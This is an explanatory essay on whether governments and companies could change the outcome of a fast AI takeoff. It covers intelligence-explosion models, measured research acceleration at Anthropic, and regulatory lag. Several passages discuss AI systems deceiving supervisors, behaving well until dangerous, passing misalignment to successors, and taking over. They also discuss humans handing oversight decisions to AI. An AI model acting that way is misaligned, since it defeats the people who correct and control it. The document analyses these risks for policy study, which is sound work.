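# Institutional quality and decision-making competence in a fast AI takeoff

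## What does the question ask?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches human experts to AI that far surpasses them. In a fast takeoff, progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens in months or less. Researchers who study the risks of AI disagree about how much human judgement would matter during a fast takeoff. Some think governments and companies could change the outcome if they were able to understand the evidence and act on it in time, which would make improving institutions urgent. Others expect the technology, or the race to build it, to determine the outcome regardless of who is in charge.

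A developer makes an AI model through a training run, a very long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well on text, code and practice tasks. A training run needs a great deal of computing power ("compute"), meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers also use for experiments and for running finished models. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train the most capable systems. Their training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The team includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading frontier developers.

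An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, and it is the main proposed cause of a fast takeoff. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They concentrate on software improvements because a developer can use better software almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

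Several things slow this acceleration. Easy discoveries run out, experiments use up scarce computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs can't be rushed. Researchers summarize part of this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, the growth of the automated workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and progress speeds up. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and when r is below 1, it slows.

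Current papers mostly use "fast takeoff" to mean years of progress compressed into months, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), kept the phrase for a transition of minutes, hours or days. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) described a machine that improves its own intelligence and so quickly surpasses the human level. People might then be as unable to negotiate with it as chimpanzees are with humans. A takeoff of three days would leave no time for hearings, and the only human decisions that count would be those made beforehand. Over nine months, a company would still have to approve new training runs, ministers would still get briefings, and rivals would have time to react. The important measure is the decision window, which is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which a decision no longer changes the outcome.

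"Outcome" also covers several things, including alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or society intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats alignment as unsolved and quotes leaders of frontier developers who say the same. A misaligned system that helps with AI research could pass its faults on to its successors. But a fast takeoff could also go badly even if AI systems were perfectly obedient. Chan and colleagues warn that new weapons or job losses might arrive faster than society can adapt, and that whoever holds the best systems might escape the checks that other states, companies and branches of government now provide. The same acceleration could also bring medical cures years or decades sooner.

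### Institutions, people and knowledge

People often speak of "better decision-making" without distinguishing the organisations that decide, the people inside them, and what those people know. Institutional quality is how well the rules, staff, information and accountability of a government, company or international body let it reach sound decisions and carry them out. Decision-making competence is how well an individual, such as a minister or chief executive, judges evidence, weighs options and acts in time. The knowledge these individuals draw on includes forecasts, social science and policy expertise.

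The American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 can be read as a failure on all of these counts. *New problem profile* (2017), by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, uses it as the opening example. Intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant 70 or 80 per cent, so the knowledge was poor by the time it reached them. The decision rested on the impressions of a few people, who did not think through how likely the estimate was to be wrong. Some critics also say that the government had already chosen war and that this choice shaped the collection of intelligence, which would be a fault in the institution. 80,000 Hours calls the causes contested, and a better forecast would have fixed only some of them.

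Capable individuals can also produce a bad collective result. *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players rarely wore helmets when they were optional, because going without one gave them a slight edge, yet almost all of them would have voted in secret for a rule requiring helmets. Each player judged his own position correctly, but the group lacked a rule. Frontier developers who would each prefer to go slower, but fear that a rival will not, are in much the same position, and training their executives in probability would do little to change it.

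Nor does knowledge settle a decision by itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently. They may also face different constraints and have different options open to them. (The report comes from the policy research organisation RAND, and language models did the primary drafting under human direction.)

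Competence is also distinct from good intentions. Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making* repeats the Effective Institutions Project's distinction between how altruistic an institution's decisions are and how technically competent it is. An institution could be strong in one and weak in the other. If one danger of a fast takeoff is that somebody seizes unchecked power, making a government with bad aims more competent increases that danger.

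### Three routes to a different outcome

Better institutions, people or knowledge could affect a fast takeoff by changing how people prepare for it, what they decide during it, and how decision-makers use AI advice.

Chan and colleagues mainly recommend preparation. They expect progress in an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to design measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. One such measure would require developers to report how much of their research AI systems are doing. Prepared measures need triggers, which are measurable events, agreed beforehand, that set off a response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should have to revise their assumptions if, for example, AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or more than half of AI research is substantially automated. They concede that events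 might overtake much of the preparation, because some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, within one to four years. They call this a reason for urgency, which is fair for measures that a government can put in place within a year but less persuasive for the rest.

Outsiders would never see many of the decisions made during a takeoff. Pistillo and colleagues list approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, releasing a model inside or outside the company, and loosening the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Today, people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members make these decisions, which have been handed over to AI less than any other part of AI research. The pressure to hand them over grows, though,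 because a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and waiting for human approval becomes the main delay once machines do most of the work. A company that stopped requiring that approval would move faster but lose most of its chances to change course.

The third route, AI advice, is the newest. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written by Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2025, warns that advanced AI might force people to make decisions in months that once took years, and suggests that AI could also provide part of the remedy. Some of the tools it describes, such as automated fact-checkers and forecasting systems, would help people find out what is true or likely. Others would help people coordinate, for instance by searching for agreements that human negotiators would miss or by checking compliance with treaties.

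The article considers three objections: companies may build these tools anyway for profit, work on them could speed up dangerous capabilities, and a group with superior forecasting or negotiating tools could use them against everyone else. Its main reply to the first is that, by default, good tools might appear only after AGI has arrived, too late to help avert a catastrophe, and that even existing tools take time to come into use. 80,000 Hours cites the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines, which was proven in the mid-2000s but did not appear in a finished vaccine until late 2020. AI advice therefore depends on preparation too, because a ministry that has never used such a system is unlikely to learn how to use it, or when to distrust it, in the middle of an emergency.

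### The counterfactual test

The question is whether the outcome of a fast takeoff would differ if better or worse decision-makers handled the same technology. This is narrower than whether a fast takeoff would go well. People who think alignment is easy can expect a good outcome without giving institutions any credit for it, while those who think alignment is close to impossible at that speed will expect a bad outcome and may also see little point in improving anybody's judgement. Competence makes the most difference when the problem is hard enough for a poor decision-maker to fail but easy enough for a realistically good one to succeed.

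MIRI's 2014 essay suggests splitting the analysis into two questions that fit this test: how hard it is to control AGI and in what respects, and then whether civilisation is competent enough to solve a problem that is hard in those ways. According to the essay, people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures, but AGI might allow only a few attempts. Its standard example of incompetence is organ donation. Many countries do not make donation opt-out, although doing so could raise donation rates and the case for it is familiar. As a counterexample, humanity got through the half-century after 1950 without the all-out nuclear war that an observer in 1950 might well have predicted. The essay is pessimistic but leaves the question open.

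The test needs a careful definition of "the same technology", because decisions taken before a takeoff can change the technology itself, by delaying a training run or favouring a safer design. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the state of science at some starting date and let everything after it vary. It should also compare institutions that could exist. A flawless world government would no doubt do better than present institutions, but it doesn't follow that a better-staffed regulator would.

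### Where the question came from

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, posed the best-known version of the question in a blog post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He asked whether the people who run governments and companies could manage the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts from those already worried about it. He was concerned because otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed AI was near had not taken its safety very seriously. He also thought that elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and that AI might arrive suddenly.

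He then made the best hopeful argument he could. He credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman but did not claim that Shulman endorsed the details. On this argument, if visible signs precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did for asteroids, and self-interest will motivate them more than it does on climate change. Such signs are likely because performance in most fields of AI improves smoothly. The measures would probably work, since leaders can find the best experts by simple means, such as checking who has won Nobel prizes, and early AI systems could help make later ones safe.

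Muehlhauser doubted every step of the hopeful argument. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance of AI arriving without visible signs above 10 per cent, and expected the safety measures to fall short. So far, the evidence on visible signs favours the hopeful side. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. The signs are patchy because companies choose what to publish, but there have been some. Muehlhauser's other two doubts, about how people respond to a warning, still stand.

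In a second post, *Elites and AI*, published on 15 June 2013, Muehlhauser (2013) answered the question "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, cautioning that the sample represented no particular group. The opinions differed most sharply over timing. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought it would become fairly clear in advance, perhaps by years, that AI able to compete broadly with humans was coming, and that developers would meet slightly easier control problems before the hardest ones. The economist James Miller worried that incentives might lead two rival states to race even if both saw the danger. Anna Salamon, then of MIRI, had a partial answer to this kind of worry, which was that nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone, so everyone has a reason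 to cooperate. Her argument holds only if the rivals agree that the danger is real.

MIRI then commissioned Jonah Sinick to study how policymakers had handled earlier risks. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) judges each case by how closely it resembles AGI. The criteria include unpredictable timing, lack of experience, the need for global coordination and for work well in advance, and whether policymakers had a personal stake in success. Climate change was a poor match, partly because its harms fall mostly on poor countries. The 2008 financial crisis was closer, and Sinick, who had been one of the optimists in Muehlhauser's collection, called the decisions behind it a "small but significant challenge" to optimism. This finding rested largely on one book about the crisis, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from the project.

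80,000 Hours came to the subject from a different direction, as a general way of doing good. In September 2017 it published Jess Whittlestone's profile *Improving institutional decision-making*, which, as Moss, Clayton and Green recall, placed better institutional decision-making "among the most pressing problems to work on". Whittlestone (2017) observed that institutions looked much like those that had failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they now had to prevent were several orders of magnitude larger. Part of the appeal was that a government that reasons better, unlike a charity that only fights malaria, might do better on many problems, including pandemics, wars, AI and problems that nobody has noticed yet.

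The revised version, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, is more guarded. It covers forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on future events), structured methods for group decisions, corporate governance, and government reform. 80,000 Hours guesses that between 100 and 1,000 people work full-time on the parts it finds most exciting. It says the people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to focus on, and it doubts whether important institutions would adopt better methods even if researchers found them.

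Much of that programme depended on having enough time. In the profile, 80,000 Hours saw a decent chance that young people could still train, enter the field and contribute before AI transformed the world. Reforming voting and changing habits in a civil service also take a long time. By 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours website listed "AI-enhanced decision making" among its emerging priorities.

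## How much time would decision-makers have?

The time available depends on how quickly AI research speeds up once AI does most of it, and on how long governments and companies take to respond. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half once AI has taken over all of the research, which has not happened yet. But by October 2026, at least one frontier developer seemed to be improving its models about twice as fast as before.

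### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of automated researchers on computing power that developers already have. They estimate that OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times smaller or larger.

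These automated researchers then improve the software. If they find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, the developer can run twice as many copies, which then look for further improvements. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

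Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues derive it from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour adds, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, as in the example of the model that needs half the computing power. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, the threshold between the two cases is r = 1.

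Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research to estimate r, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements have recently needed to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress that would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

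Most of the acceleration comes late. On the same figures, the first three doublings take ten and a half months and the remaining six take less than seven. A government that checked after ten and a half months would find AI improving a little more than twice as fast as at the start. It might reasonably conclude that it had plenty of time, even though the tenfold pace was about half a year away.

### What could slow it down

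The estimates of r, which is supposed to capture how ideas get harder to find, are imprecise. In the least certain of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The intervals for two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, so their result depends on where one draws the field's boundaries.

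The data come from years in which developers were also using increasing amounts of computing power, and some gains that look like better software may have depended on it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and because many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

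The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. It assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. In standard economic theory, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. With the same r but a λ of 1, the result is about 23 months. That is still a fast takeoff, but the extra half year is a lot of time for a government in an emergency.

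Limited computing power is a second friction, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some of the behaviour of large models from small ones, and they might get better at it. Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research much better than biology, because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change improved a model.

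Tasks that resist automation are a third bottleneck. If machines did nine-tenths of a job instantly, the last tenth would still take as long as before, so the whole job would go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human review becoming the constraint once its Claude models were producing large amounts of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a model by Tom Davidson and others that covers both software and chips, automation can outrun such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough. But there is no good evidence on which tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

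The last friction is waiting for long training runs to finish. Developers could improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, and they reach infinity on a particular date whenever growth is faster than exponential. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time is fixed, however large the improvements are, because the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. He also shows that the prediction of infinity comes partly from the kind of equation modellers chose. If software improved at a rate of A × log(A), for example, growth would eventually overtake every exponential but would never reach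 infinity on any date.

This result is less reassuring for a minister than it might seem. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects literally infinite growth, and a tenfold acceleration doesn't require it. However, the generation time helps determine how many chances there would be to decide. If each round took three months, Chan and colleagues' 17 months would contain five or six rounds, with a decision before each about whether to start it. Each decision could also be harder than the last because, as Ord warns, larger jumps between models would prevent society from learning from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

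### How far research has sped up

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Progress has not sped up to match. Much of the additional code may be long-winded, or may do things that nobody would have bothered to program before, as researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out in July. The same applies to people's working speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a best guess that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models, and the post's author thought the real gain in working speed was nearer 1.55.)

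Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", as a warning threshold. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

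METR had people working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

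The main measurement behind this was an index of scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate progress on vaguer work such as deciding what to research.

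Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but considered this figure very uncertain. AI mostly assisted human researchers and seldom did whole projects alone. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

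Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would add to the danger. This is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave governments relying on the judgement of a few people who have seen the data.

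The warning was also late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old pace, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate. Forecasters had not given earlier warning either. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

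A doubling doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up even if the company adds no people or computing power. Anthropic's acceleration doesn't by itself show this, since the company kept adding chips throughout. Before METR's report, Chan and colleagues drew on the economists' paper and judged that productivity gains were still below the threshold for an intelligence explosion but probably approaching it.

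Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill were more cautious about their own conclusions in a note for METR (2026). They wrote that progress might speed up and then fizzle out because of shortages of data or chips, or because AI proves good at research without improving as much at anything else. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these possibilities and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they called the numbers in their model a very loose first draft.

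METR found no sign inside Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. It calls for more systematic reporting, because nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

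None of these sources gives a date for full automation. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every three months, and Chan and colleagues extend this trend to find that AI might carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. If full automation came then, their 17-month figure would put the tenfold pace at the end of 2029, about three years after METR's report. This date is only illustrative, because AI research involves more than projects of that length. The most important decisions would probably have to come well before the pace reached its peak.

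### The case for a slower takeoff

Some critics think the physical world will limit the speed of a takeoff. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments would have to wait for the results. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. New weapons, drugs and materials also need tests that take time, so Luuk expects an "explosion in slow motion", in which major breakthroughs take months or years even with a superintelligent AI.

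Luuk illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses, many of them worthless. Greater intelligence helps the agent pick good hypotheses but does not shorten the tests, so its advantage is limited. An agent nine times as likely as another to go straight for the best hypothesis can finish at most nine times as fast. When Luuk made each test a hundred times slower, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time instead of 9.4. In the fast, digital version, compulsory approvals cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because it wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting for permission took up most of its time.

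The simulation isn't evidence that intelligence fails to shorten experiments, because Luuk built that in as an assumption. He says it isn't a model of real AI systems, and he accepts that digital fields are an exception because trial and error can run at computer speed. Software research is one of those fields, so his argument applies mainly to what happens after AI has become very capable. His argument is also directed at takeoffs of minutes to weeks, and breakthroughs that arrive within months would still be fast for a legislature.

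Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades because society will be slow to put it to use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. On this view, policymakers have time to respond as problems appear, and should use it to make society more resilient.

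The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replied that people had adopted language models unusually quickly and that past technologies were a poor guide to one that can do research. The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A hospital or a bank may well need years to reorganise itself around AI, but a frontier developer can use a new model in its own research straight away, as METR found Anthropic doing. The normal-technology view is therefore stronger on jobs and economic growth than on the speed of AI research itself, or on dangers that begin inside a developer's own data centres. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because running experiments, building supply chains and complying with regulations all take time.

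### Laws and people at ten times the pace

Legislation is slow even when the subject is urgent. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the act didn't enter into force until August 2024, and its duties apply in stages after that. New York was quicker with the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI safety. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives a government a full view of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure.

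As a simplified example, suppose the pace of AI progress rises exponentially to ten times its starting level over 18 months. A regulator that spends those 18 months writing a rule will have lived through about 5.9 years of progress at the starting pace. The wait of about a year between signing the RAISE Act and applying it would span 2.4 years of progress at the beginning of the period and 5.1 years at the end. If the pace then stayed at ten times the starting level, a law proposed on the first day that took as long as the AI Act to enter into force would do so after about 24 years of progress.

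The figures are lower if the acceleration comes late. In Chan and colleagues' own calculation, nine doublings fit into 17 months. At the starting pace they would have taken about 40 months, so the regulator would face 3.4 years of progress. The finished rule would be less out of date, but the pace of progress would be changing fastest just as the rule took effect.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the world could make a century of technological progress in a decade once AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans. They estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

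To illustrate this, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Thirty newly independent countries write their constitutions within one year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human thought, conversation and learning don't speed up along with technology, and that many political institutions keep to fixed schedules. They suggest imagining the past century with every invention arriving on its actual date, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. History would turn out the same if people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, but without that speedup, officials would have less time to understand each new development and face more pressure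 to act on it. A safety committee that meets once a month would have ten months' worth of change to consider at every meeting. AI advisers could help a good deal, but people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do.

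## Why might institutions make little difference?

Sceptics have at least six arguments that institutions won't much affect the outcome of a fast takeoff. A safety committee may seem to matter little if it falls ten months behind between meetings. The arguments rest on different assumptions about the technology and the people in charge, and not all of them are compatible. For instance, if a few executives will decide everything, their judgement still matters.

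### There is no time for reform

A commenter on an internet forum about AI risk argued that making civilisation more competent is not a realistic way to make AI safe if less than three years separate AI that could greatly improve institutions from AI that could destroy humanity. The commenter's reason was that large institutions rarely change that quickly, even with AI to help them.

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, writes that AI developers could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but that if they move too slowly, someone less cautious could cause one. A reader hoped that new institutions, such as prediction markets and improved voting systems, might help society make wiser decisions, but admitted that they could take decades to mature. Karnofsky replied that this was a good goal but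 not his focus, partly because the timing mismatch was a big problem.

The three years in this argument begin only when AI can already transform institutions, so reformers also have the time before then. Many useful changes are much smaller than a new voting system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments could relax the rules, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and start training staff now. They could also agree on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, because a series of modest advances might never produce a moment when everybody accepts that something serious is happening.

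It is also uncertain that transformative AI will arrive so soon. Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his median date for it was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. He thinks governments should hedge against an early arrival while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

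Even *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably cause human extinction, calls for a rapid policy response, though it describes governments as unprepared for the pace of AI. One commenter on *The Problem*, however, thought that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would make it much more complicated to judge whether an AI takeover was likely.

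The argument therefore counts against slow reforms if the takeoff comes soon. On Ord's median, a reform that took until 2036 would have a slightly better than even chance of being ready in time. On the previous section's illustrative dates, which have a tenfold pace arriving at the end of 2029, it would be at least six years late. Neither date is a reason to delay changes that a ministry could make this year.

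### Alignment decides everything

Competence would make little difference if alignment were so easy that even a badly run developer could manage it, or so hard that even the best-run developer would fail. Some sceptics think that one of these is the case.

In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argued that avoiding an AI takeover might be easy enough for humanity to manage without much "dignity", meaning without trying very seriously. He imagined a future in which the field studying misaligned AI hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and he still gave humanity a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover.

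He hoped that AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align, though he found it equally plausible that aligning it would be "fiendishly hard". A model that learns from huge amounts of human writing acquires many human concepts, perhaps including the idea of doing what a supervisor really wants. If basic checks made cheating difficult, a little more training might be enough to make the model act on that idea. Companies would have ordinary commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, to test their models thoroughly. Aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could do safety research, repair security holes or help demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments acted.

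One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has since weakened. In early 2023, the most capable models had received little training based on the results of long tasks. He saw this as favourable, because such training can reward a model for deceiving its supervisors, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. Developers now rely on this kind of training for mathematics and coding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment is possible but very hard. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that they could work out the methods themselves with a century of unlimited retries. But he expects a sufficiently powerful misaligned system to kill everyone, so developers must succeed on the "first critical try", and competition from rivals limits their time.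 Practice on weaker systems helps only up to a point, because some faults, such as a system behaving well in order to deceive its developers, may not appear until the system is already dangerous.

Both halves of the argument could be right and the conclusion could still be wrong, because alignment might be neither easy nor nearly impossible. Karnofsky thought humanity could be doomed even if everything people tried went well, or fine even if it all went badly, but that between these extremes "every little bit" helped. He compared flawed safety measures to a mosquito net with holes, which still gives some protection.

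He also wrote that humanity was not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve on which effort makes a large difference in the middle and little at either end. An effort that doubles the odds of success raises a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent chance to only 0.2 per cent and a 99 per cent chance to 99.5 per cent. In July 2025, Karnofsky told Wiblin that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but that things still had a roughly 50/50 chance of going well. If he is right, the world is on the steep part of the curve. His figure is a personal judgement, though, and people who accept Yudkowsky's reasoning would put the chance far lower.

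Yudkowsky's half of the argument also leaves institutions an important decision. He thinks alignment is so hard largely because developers have too little time and only one try, and governments could give them more time. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, he called for a shutdown of all large training runs, a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If alignment is close to impossible at speed, whether to proceed at all matters more than anything engineers do afterwards, and politicians can decide that. The argument that institutions make little difference therefore holds only for a project already committed to going ahead, and only if alignment is either extremely easy or extremely hard.

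### Aligned superintelligence can handle the rest

Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so other problems would no longer matter, while an aligned one could solve those problems better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand just before AI transforms the field will find them only a few years sooner than AI would. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably arrive late. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait. The plainest is that some will arrive before a superintelligence exists to solve them. For instance, AI might distort public debate before anyone can use AI to manage the distortion competently.

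The most serious of these early problems is that a company's leaders or a faction within a government could use AI of intermediate ability to seize complete control. A later superintelligence would not undo this, because the same people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before that of an AI takeover, since it is surely easier for AI to take over on behalf of willing humans who are already powerful than on its own.

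Some other problems can only be dealt with well before they arise. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. The paper also predicts major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules written before a takeoff could still be in force when AI makes it possible to mine asteroids or send probes to other stars. Countries could also agree early on not to launch probes beyond the solar system for the time being, and wait for a superintelligence to help them decide how to settle space.

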